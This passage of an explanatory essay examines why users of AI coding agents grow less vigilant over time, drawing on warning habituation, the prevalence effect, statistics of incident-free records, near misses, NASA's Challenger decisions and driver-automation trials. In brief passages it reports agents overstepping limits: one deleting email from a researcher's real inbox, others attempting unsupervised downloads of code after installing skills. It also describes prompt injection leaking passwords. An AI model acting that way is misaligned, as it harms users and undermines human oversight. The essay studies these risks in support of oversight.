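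Vance and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour in a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday, the students chose three apps from an online store and installed them on their own phones. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four alarming permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had used a quiz to check that they knew the four. One group always saw warnings in the same design, while the other saw warnings whose colours, symbols and animations kept changing.

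Both groups at first rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with the unchanging design rejected 55%, and the group with varied designs rejected 76%.

These students also had an incident-free record, because the researchers had made sure that the apps were safe. Part of the decline could therefore come from learning, as students may have concluded that the warnings did not signal real danger. But ignoring a warning was equally harmless for the group that saw varied designs, so the gap of 21 percentage points between the groups is best explained by the design, and therefore by habituation. The 11-point fall among students who saw varied designs could come from learning, remaining habituation, or boredom with a daily chore.

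Students in the experiment paid more attention to warnings after a break of a day or more, so the testers in Anthropic's study, who caught 5% of dangerous commands late in a session, might do better the next morning. But the students' attention still declined over three weeks, despite the nights and weekends in between, so some of the decline in an agent user would probably persist too.

### Why people miss rare dangers

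Even an observer who never tires of the prompts can be affected by the rarity of problems. People searching for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

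The usual explanation is that searchers learn that most images contain no target, so they demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up sooner. Both changes save time and reduce false alarms, but they also make searchers miss more real targets, even though the targets are no harder to see.

Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of the images the radiologists saw showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. The clinic and the laboratory differ in other ways, but radiologists probably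 try harder when they think the patients are real.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the effect to mind wandering. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in how often people missed rare and common targets.

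That account may fit permission prompts better than the usual one. The user of an agent has only a line or two of text to read, which is easier than finding a faint shape in a complicated image, as a radiologist must. When the search is easy, the rarity of targets may matter less. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no prevalence effect in a relatively easy medical task, even among novices. A user who misses an obviously dangerous command probably approved it while thinking about something else, rather than searching the prompt and giving up too soon.

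Adding a second reviewer does not reliably prevent misses. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that groups of people labelling images also missed more targets when targets were rare, because rarity biases everyone in the same direction. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced errors. But in one case where targets made up 10% of the images, the typical person missed more than half of the targets, and adding people made the group's answer worse.

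Because of the prevalence effect, a human checker may catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as the agent becomes safer. Researchers who study automation describe a related problem, automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it has worked well so far. The total number of missed errors can still fall, however, because there are fewer errors to miss. On Wolfe and colleagues' figures, a searcher who looks at 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets when half of the images contain one, and 3 of 10 when 1% do.

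When targets become extremely rare, the total number of misses can rise. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At those rates, in 10,000 searches, players would miss about 8 of the 100 appearances of an item that appears 1% of the time, and about 11 of the 15 appearances of an item that appears 0.15% of the time. The comparison is rough because the rates are averages over many items, but it shows that when a danger becomes rarer, people can miss a large enough share of it to cancel out the benefit.

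The risk that experienced users miss more is less of a worry at permission prompts, because people already miss so many harmful actions there. If harmful actions become five times rarer, as in the earlier example of a programmer whose agent improved, the share that people miss would have to rise fivefold to cancel the gain. That is impossible if they already miss more than a fifth. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% even early in a session, so their miss rate could not have risen much.

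## How much does an incident-free record prove about an agent's safety?

A few hundred sessions without an incident are good evidence that an agent rarely causes common kinds of harm, but weak evidence about a disaster that might happen once in several thousand sessions. The calculations behind this rely on assumptions that agents often violate, so a real record usually proves less than calculated.

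### Why clean use should raise trust

A session without harm is slightly more likely with a safe agent than with a dangerous one, so each clean session is a reason to trust the agent a little more. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much. Suppose a system causes harm in either 1% or 0.5% of trials. After 520 trials without harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall to about one fourteenth of what they were. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 trials cut the odds by less than a quarter. Kaur's trials are test prompts for an AI model, but the arithmetic is the same for sessions with an agent.

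Safety engineers also extend trust in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving cars. The operator limits the risk while there is little evidence, and safe driving then justifies wider deployment. A user who starts an agent on throwaway scripts and widens its permissions after each month without an incident does something similar. Unlike most users, who presumably rely on intuition, the engineers calculate how much safe operation to expect at each stage.

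### The rule of three

Suppose an agent causes an incident in a fraction p of sessions, and that one session has no influence on the next. The chance of n clean sessions in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p would make a long clean run very unlikely, so a long clean run counts against it. Statisticians usually reject any value that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject, the 95% upper bound, satisfies

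(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this rule of three to doctors in a 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) return to one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. An older contrast dye used in radiology causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new dye has one. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made the same point to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were claiming to have had no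 deaths or complications.

After 500 clean sessions, the upper bound on an agent's incident rate is 0.6%, or one session in 167. Much shorter records prove very little. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), Taneja and Weber, whose company sells software that controls what agents may do, examine the common rule of letting an agent proceed alone after ten clean approvals. That record can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. The 3/n shortcut, where n is the number of clean trials, overstates the bound when n is small and would give 30% here.

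### Laplace's rule and prior beliefs

The upper bound is the worst rate that the record can't exclude, which is different from a best estimate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a formula for the best estimate in the eighteenth century. It starts from a uniform prior, the assumption that before the first session every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Bayes' rule then weights each rate p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that it would have produced the clean run. The weighted average is

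∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After ten clean sessions, the estimated chance of an incident in the next one is 1/12, or 8.3%. After 500 it is about 0.2%, a third of the upper bound.

A small risk per session adds up over many sessions. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that someone who starts out knowing nothing about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should expect an even chance that it runs for another t hours without failing. By the same reasoning, a user whose agent has caused no trouble for six months has about an even chance of another six months without trouble.

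The uniform prior is unrealistic, though, because it puts half of the probability on agents that cause an incident in most sessions. Winkler and colleagues argue for a prior based on what people already know. If doctors expect the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky, then after 167 patients without a reaction they should estimate the risk at 0.022%. That is about 80 times lower than the 1.8% from the rule of three.

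This is the best argument for trusting an agent early, but most of the confidence comes from prior belief and very little from the record. The doctors had long experience with a similar dye. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that software usually offers anything comparable, since no one has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They also show that an observer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to claim that it will typically run for a million hours before failing must have more or less believed that before the test.

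### How long must the record be before skipping checks pays?

Suppose that checking an agent's work takes $10 of a developer's time per session and would prevent every incident, and that an incident costs $50,000. Skipping the checks saves money if incidents occur in fewer than one in 5,000 sessions (10/50,000). To rule out any higher rate at 95% confidence, the developer needs 3 × 5,000 = 15,000 sessions without an incident. At five sessions a day, every day, that takes more than eight years.

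The table also shows how easily a bad agent could build a clean record. Its last column is for an agent with an incident rate of 0.1%, five times the break-even rate. Skipping the checks on this agent saves $10 a session but costs $50 a session in expected harm.

| Clean sessions | 95% upper bound | Laplace's estimate | Chance that the bad agent gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 1.9% | 95% |
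| 500 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 61% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 0.007% | almost none |

After 500 sessions, 61% of the developers who stop checking this agent would still have a clean record. They would probably feel they had been proved right to stop, even if they had none of the biases that distort people's judgment of rare events.

A developer who only wants the best result on average doesn't need to be 95% sure. Winkler and colleagues recommend using the average estimate rather than the upper bound for decisions like this one, and Laplace's estimate falls to the break-even rate after about 5,000 clean sessions. After 500, it still implies that skipping the check saves $10 a session at an expected loss of about $100. A developer with good independent reasons to think the agent is safe could stop checking sooner.

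The answer also depends on how good the checks are. If a developer's checks catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, dropping them lets through only a little more harm. The break-even rate rises to about 0.15%, and roughly 2,000 clean sessions are enough to rule out a higher rate. That developer might gain more by improving the checks than by dropping them.

### Cars and aircraft

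Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, calculating how far the cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The United States has 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are far more common, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles would be enough for either measure.

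The most critical computers in airliners must usually have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate such reliability. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either, because the faults that show up often get fixed first, leaving the rare ones. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

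Few users need an agent to be as reliable as a flight computer. But serious coding accidents can easily happen in fewer than one in 500 sessions and still be common enough to matter, and a single user's record can't distinguish an agent with that accident rate from a safe one.

### What the calculations take for granted

So far, this section has treated each clean session as an independent draw from the same pool. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical bounds for AI agents, warns that such bounds hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, and that the bounds can change substantially when the assumptions change. At least six assumptions are doubtful for agents.

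An incident-free record is evidence only about the kinds of task it covers. If 480 of a user's 500 clean sessions were small scripts and 20 involved a customer database, the record for database work is only 20 sessions long, and the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 14%. For this reason, *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in systems such as self-driving cars, keeps a separate failure rate for each kind of situation. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knows how to convert one figure into the other. A change in the task can also look minor to the user. Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, used an agent that had behaved well on a small test inbox, but it began deleting email from her real one.

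The bound on the failure rate assumes that the agent stays the same. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, say that a failure-free count must start again whenever the software changes, unless someone can justify carrying it over. Anthropic changes Claude Code daily and replaces the model inside it every few months. If 500 clean sessions are spread evenly over five models, the current model has only 100 of them, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 3%. Discarding the other 400 would usually be too strict, since a new model is often safer than the last. But a user who counts them is assuming that this is true of the current model, and a fix for one fault can introduce another.

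The upper bound on the failure rate assumes that the trials are independent, but a user who runs much the same job in the same project every day is repeating one test many times. If 500 sessions contain only about 50 different situations, the bound is closer to 6% than to 0.6%. Taneja and Weber therefore treat their required numbers of clean approvals as minimums. Daniels and Tudor give the extreme case of a program that can't handle 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen about 35,000 hours of perfect operation before it failed, as it was certain to, on 29 February 2020.

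**Users may not notice every incident.** If they notice only one in ten, 500 clean sessions are compatible with a true incident rate of up to 6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects whenever a study found none. Agent users often don't look hard. In the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects even though they knew that passing the tests proved little. Users who check less also find fewer of the incidents that occur, which makes the record look cleaner. If they take the cleaner record as a reason to check even less, they can end up checking much less than they did at first, even if the agent hasn't improved.

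**The formulas assume that no attacker chooses when incidents happen.** They treat incidents as chance events that occur at a steady average rate. But an attacker decides when to plant a prompt injection, and may prefer to target users who have already switched off their checks. An agent that has never been attacked has no record of resisting attacks, however many incident-free sessions it has completed. Statistics can't easily make up for this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested a method for certifying AI systems against attackers who adapt. The method gave no false assurances, but only because it gave no assurances at all.

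An agent's incident-free record may depend on the safeguards around it. Taneja and Weber had an agent install 53 skills (instructions that teach an agent a new task), all of which a public registry had rated clean. In 23 of the installations, the agent attempted an action that the company's software never allows without supervision, usually downloading code from the internet and running it immediately. The software stopped all 23 attempts. The figure is high partly because the researchers picked skills whose documentation described such actions. Nothing bad happened in any of the 53 installations, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude from this that the software was unnecessary.

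The same problem arises whenever a user builds up a record with a safeguard on and then uses it to justify turning the safeguard off. The record measures how often harm got past the safeguard, but the user needs to know how often the agent would cause harm without it. Taneja and Weber know of no way to work out the second rate from a log of approvals. A user who knows from other data how much the safeguard catches can make a rough correction. If auto mode catches 89% of dangerous commands, as it did in Anthropic's experiment, 500 clean sessions in auto mode are compatible with harmful attempts in more than 5% of sessions, about nine times the usual bound of 0.6%. The higher number is the relevant one for a user moving from auto mode to bypass mode. If human review is as weak as the testers' was, the bound rises only to about 0.7%.

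### When a clean record is good evidence

A clean record is most useful for harms that are frequent and easy to see. If an agent broke the build (left the project unable to compile or run) in one session out of 20, the user would almost certainly notice within a few weeks. Taneja and Weber calculate that 59 clean runs are enough to rule out a failure rate of 5%, and 29 are enough for 10%. A developer who has read two months of an agent's documentation changes and found them all correct has good reason to skim the next one.

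Limiting the damage an agent can do also shortens the record a user needs. Suppose the agent in the earlier example works in a sandbox on a project with good backups, so the most it can cost the developer is $500 of repair work. The break-even rate rises from 0.02% to 2%, and the number of clean sessions needed falls from 15,000 to about 150, which is a month of use. A developer can set up a sandbox in an afternoon, but no individual could realistically collect the 15,000 clean sessions needed to justify giving the agent the same freedom without one.

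Taneja and Weber make a similar distinction in their own product. Of the 33 kinds of action it recognises, 13 never become automatic, however clean the record, including deleting a repository, reading credentials and releasing software to customers. The rest become automatic only after the user approves an unbroken run of actions, and one rejection sets the count back to zero. If an agent fails 5% of the time, it takes an average of 392 prompts to get 59 approvals in a row, and by then the user may well have stopped reading the prompts.

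For rare and serious harms, only records that pool many users are long enough. A company with 100 developers, each running five sessions a day, reaches 15,000 sessions in 30 working days. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products have proved extremely reliable over such pooled use. For example, Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990.

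Pooling has its own problems. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no assurance that any of them would last two hours. Likewise, thousands of short sessions are little help in judging an agent left running overnight. A pooled record also depends on users reporting what went wrong. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that guidance for drug companies advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The guidance says it is better to apply the rule of three to the number of patients studied.

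Anthropic's internal log contains several incidents, so the pooled record for coding agents is not clean. Someone with 500 incident-free sessions should give those incidents more weight than their own record, at least if they use the agent for similar work. A vendor would also have to publish the number of sessions its log covers, and how thoroughly it searched for unreported incidents, before the log could give users an incident rate to compare with their own break-even point.

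## Why do people and organisations underrate harms they have not yet met?

The simplest reason is that a short record usually contains fewer rare harms than their long-run rate implies, so people who judge by what they have seen often underestimate the risk, even if they reason perfectly well. Psychologists disagree about how much bias adds to this error. People in organisations sometimes do see warning signs but get used to them.

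### Learning the odds by experience

People can learn how likely a harm is from a description, such as the leaflet in a box of pills, or from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two in an experiment with 100 students in Israel. Each student was given three of six problems, and each problem was a choice between two gambles. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw only two buttons, and each click drew one outcome at random from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked, free of charge, before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

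One of the problems resembles the decision whether to keep checking an agent. Students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, since the average loss is 3.2 points. Among students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled outcomes.

Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if the students who sampled gave rare outcomes too little weight. But part of this gap may come from the group that read the odds, because people who read the odds tend to choose as if rare events were more likely than they are.

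The students who sampled made few draws, with a median of 15 per problem, or about seven from each button. Seven draws from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss will contain no loss 48% of the time. In the loss problem, 12 of the 25 students met the big loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Recent draws also seemed to matter more. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, while the first half predicted 59%. So users may also give too little weight to a harm they met long ago.

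Each point was worth two cents, and a "rare" event had a probability of up to 20%. The size of the effect may therefore be different for a programmer with a live database, but the sampling problem is the same. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and 1,000 people each use it 750 times. Each person then has a 0.999⁷⁵⁰, or about 47%, chance of encountering no harm.

| Harms met in 750 uses | Users, out of 1,000 | Harm rate in their own record |
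|---|---|---|
| None | 472 | Zero |
| One | 355 | 1 in 750 |
| Two or more | 173 | 1 in 375 or higher |

Taken together, these records show the correct rate of harm, about 750 harms in 750,000 uses. But nearly half of the users have seen nothing go wrong, and after only 250 uses each, the share was 78%. These figures assume that users notice every harm. If users judge the danger by their own records, those who have seen no harm will underrate it, and those who have seen two or more harms will overrate it.

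### How much of the effect is bad luck in sampling?

People who learn the odds by sampling may seem to give rare events too little weight only because, by bad luck, they have seen too few of them. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar raised this objection in 2006, and Barron and Ursino (2013) describe it in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) is the largest test of this, covering more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap between people who sampled and people who read the odds was 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another, much less than the 36 points in the original experiment. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky. When both were risky, it nearly disappeared on one measure and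 shrank considerably on the other. Checking every action is roughly a safe option if the checks work, since it takes a small, certain amount of effort. If the checks catch as little as Anthropic's testers did, the user is choosing between two risky options.

Wulff and colleagues conclude that small samples are the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of the choices that people made after sampling as much as they wanted, they had never seen at least one of the possible outcomes. But the gap doesn't disappear when researchers remove the bad luck, and how much remains depends on how they do it:

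- When researchers took what one person had sampled and showed it to another person as written odds, the gap was 4.8 points in one study and 10 in another. This method can make the gap look too small, because someone who never drew the rare outcome passes on a trivial choice, such as nothing against a certain gain.
- When researchers made everyone draw a large sample, the gap was still about 15 to 20 points.
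- When Wulff and colleagues picked out the cases in which people happened to see roughly the true odds, there was still a gap in five of the six problems with enough data.

These results differ too much to give a single figure for sampling error's share of the effect, and the cause of the rest is unclear. Wulff and colleagues list 26 analyses of how much weight people give to rare events, compared with how often they have seen them. Of these, 12 found too little weight and 14 found too much. In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found that the gap reverses once they control for sampling biases. It is therefore safer to say that a user with a clean record hasn't seen enough to know the risk than to say that the human mind ignores rare events.

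Publishing the true rate of harm should help if lack of information is the main problem, but the effect may not last. In experiments, people who had been told the odds chose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the certain loss at first, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they preferred the gamble. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) treats description and experience as two powerful but imperfect ways to learn about risk. An agent user typically gets a lot of experience but little description, such as Claude Code's one-time warning about bypass mode.

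### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but by luck did not. For example, an agent might try to delete a customer database and fail only because its password had expired the day before. People often become less careful after a near miss, when they should become more careful because it reveals a danger that an uneventful session doesn't.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, first asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Each participant read a version in which the manager's decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but rated the manager differently after a failure. An organisation that judges people this way will reward decisions that nearly ended in disaster.

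Dillon and Tinsley then ran experiments in which participants had to make a risky decision themselves. In one, which they later described with Peter Madsen in the Harvard Business Review, participants operated a simulated Mars rover as a sandstorm approached. Driving through the storm carried a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Some participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of those participants drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

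This could be sensible. If the risk were 40% per storm, a rover would survive three storms in a row only about one time in five, so surviving them is some reason to doubt the figure. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggests that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds. A programmer might likewise still put an agent's chance of doing damage at 1% but worry about it less.

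Near misses don't always have this effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in a later paper, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Other details can change how they see it. In an experiment with a hurricane threat, people who heard about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing. This did not happen when the near miss included some vivid harm. Sandman (2015), who advises on how to communicate risk, suggests that people take a near miss as a warning if they already know that the behaviour often causes accidents, and as evidence of safety if they don't.

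The effect of a near-loss may also depend on the setting. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) found that near-losses changed how much insurance people bought and sold when they had to guess what others would do, but not how they valued it individually.

Most users of agents probably don't know how often a given action goes wrong, so if Sandman's hypothesis is right, they would find near misses reassuring. They may also fail to recognise a near miss. If the agent reports that its deletion failed and then finishes the task some other way, the user could easily remember the session as a success.

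### When early harm makes people too cautious

Early bad luck can instead lead people to overrate a risk. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either.

The effect does not require fear or dislike of risk. People return to options that have gone well and avoid those that have gone badly. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell says that people who learn this way correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Someone who overrates an option keeps using it and eventually finds out the truth, but someone who underrates it stops, gets no new information and stays wrong. Denrell extends the theory to people who use the disappointing option less rather than giving it up.

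Experience can make people more willing to accept risk or less. In the button experiments, clicking was free and a bad draw did no harm, so students had no reason to avoid a button that had started badly. Real users do have a reason to avoid an agent that starts badly. If an agent wrecks someone's project in the first week, that person may give up on agents altogether, even if the agent would have caused no more trouble for years.

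The hot stove effect offers little protection against very rare harms, because few people experience one early. If a harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 uses, only about 5% of users will experience it in their first 50 uses. The other 95% may be too optimistic, and it could take a disaster to correct them.

It can also mislead everyone else. Suppose that in the earlier example everyone who meets a harm stops using the agent. By the 750th use, only the 472 people who have never had a problem are left. A newcomer who asks them how safe the agent is will hear only truthful reports that nothing has gone wrong.

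How much cautious users keep learning about an agent depends on the form their caution takes. People in manual mode still see what the agent proposes to do, so they can find out that they were too worried. People who stop using the agent learn nothing more about it. People in bypass mode who have stopped watching also learn little, because they will notice a disaster but not the near misses that might have warned them.

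### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, with the second as a backup. Engineers had been finding damage to these rings for years.

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term normalization of deviance for the process by which an organisation comes to treat departures from its safety rules as normal because nothing has gone wrong. The original design of the shuttle's boosters allowed for no damage to the O-rings, but NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, moved away from that standard one step at a time.

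| Date | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a test, the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing | Thiokol judged the joint good enough to fly |
| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight | Flights continued |
| February 1984 | More O-rings came back eroded | Engineers cited tests in which rings with deeper damage still sealed |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, gas had blown past the first ring in two joints | Thiokol called this undesirable but acceptable |
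| April 1985 | A first ring failed to seal, and gas damaged the backup | NASA imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for each flight |

In Vaughan's account, engineers followed the same procedure each time. They found a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially, reviewed the evidence and accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. They compared new damage with what they had accepted the last time rather than with the original standard. Each safe flight became evidence for accepting slightly more damage. No one had to break a rule, so Vaughan rejects the common explanation that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

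On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation.

One objection to Vaughan's account is that not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote a memo warning that a failure of the joint could kill people. Another objection is that pressure from above also seems to have mattered on the evening before the launch, when a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Vaughan replies that schedule pressure was part of the culture that made the decision seem reasonable, and that Thiokol's engineers had themselves recommended flying after earlier damage. This explains the years before the launch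 better than the final evening, when the engineers did object.

Poor statistical analysis may explain part of the decision without any theory of culture. When the engineers and managers discussed temperature, they looked mainly at flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included flights without O-ring damage, and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

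Normalization of deviance is also much easier to recognise after a disaster than before one. Organisations go through much the same steps when they relax a rule that experience has shown to be too strict, but those cases are rarely written about. If Vaughan is right, NASA's mistake was to let its standard for acceptable damage shift a long way without anyone checking the total change. A company that lets agents do more each quarter could compare its current settings with its original policy and ask whether it would have approved the whole change at once.

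The idea has spread beyond spaceflight. In *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, Banja (2010) applies it to hospitals and argues that even flagrant departures from standards of practice can persist there for years.

### Have AI companies and their users made the same mistake?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in December 2025 that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security. A language model doesn't follow instructions consistently, he wrote, especially when an attacker has planted their own, yet companies let its output trigger actions with real consequences. Because this usually goes well, he argued, they become less careful or drop human oversight on the grounds that "it worked last time".

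Willison (2025) recommended the essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his widely read programming blog. He had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm serious enough to make headlines. The research on decisions from experience gives this worry some support, since people who have read about a danger may still give more weight to their own months without an incident.

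Rehberger's logic is sound, because a period without attacks doesn't test whether a system can resist them. His claim about companies' motives has less support. Companies may also drop oversight because the models have improved, they have added other safeguards, or reviewing everything costs too much. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents relax after an agent has performed reliably, which fits his account but doesn't rule out these other explanations.

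The comparison with Challenger doesn't fit many individual users. The shuttle engineers had seen damaged O-rings and talked themselves into accepting the damage, so their record was not incident-free. A programmer who has used an agent for six months and seen nothing alarming hasn't explained away any warning signs. That person's problem is a small sample, and the remedy is better information. People who keep seeing warnings and dismissing them need a different remedy, such as a limit they can't waive by themselves.

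Many users have no safety rule to depart from, either. Someone who turns off permission prompts on a personal laptop may be unwise, but isn't breaking any policy. The nearest thing to a rule is Anthropic's advice to use bypass mode only in isolated environments. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the sessions that begin in bypass mode run in such environments, so nobody outside the company can tell how often users depart from the advice.

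Vendors' position is much closer to NASA's. According to a summary of Rehberger's essay on daily.dev, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge weaknesses such as prompt injection and data theft, while competition pushes them to release agents anyway. Anthropic's internal log of deleted branches and misplaced access tokens records warning signs, much as the reports of eroded O-rings did.

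Anthropic responded to those signs by building the auto mode classifier, and it justified making auto mode the default with an experiment, not just a lack of accidents. That is better evidence than NASA had for its waivers, although it comes from a company that benefits from the decision. The classifier missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's own test, so a known risk remains. If Anthropic later accepted a higher miss rate because 17% had caused no disaster, it would repeat the pattern Vaughan describes.

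Agent users can get less warning of a serious failure than the shuttle engineers did. The O-rings eroded a little at a time, and NASA recovered the boosters and could measure the damage after almost every flight. A prompt injection may leave no partial damage to find. The first one an agent obeys can leak a company's passwords, even after hundreds of sessions with no visible sign of a problem.

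## What happened when drivers used automation for weeks without a crash?

In several small field trials, many drivers paid less attention to the road after a few weeks in a car that partly steered itself. Others were distracted almost from the start. Nobody has established whether the distraction led to more crashes.

These cars had partial driving automation, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows down for vehicles ahead. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, because the system can't handle many ordinary road features. Driving such a car is the closest parallel in transport to supervising an agent on auto-approve, since in both cases a person watches a system that nearly always works and seldom has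 to intervene. Crashes are also rare enough that most people commute for a month without one, even if they watch the road badly.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to volunteers around Boston and asked them to drive as they would in their own. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist. Analysts checked video of the drivers for disengagement, which meant handling a phone or the car's electronics, or taking both hands off the wheel.

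IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported that drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month as at the beginning. After correcting errors in the video coding, the researchers found that drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged after a month, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The second figure is so large partly because hands-free driving was very rare at first. In a later analysis of the same ten people, hands-free driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist.

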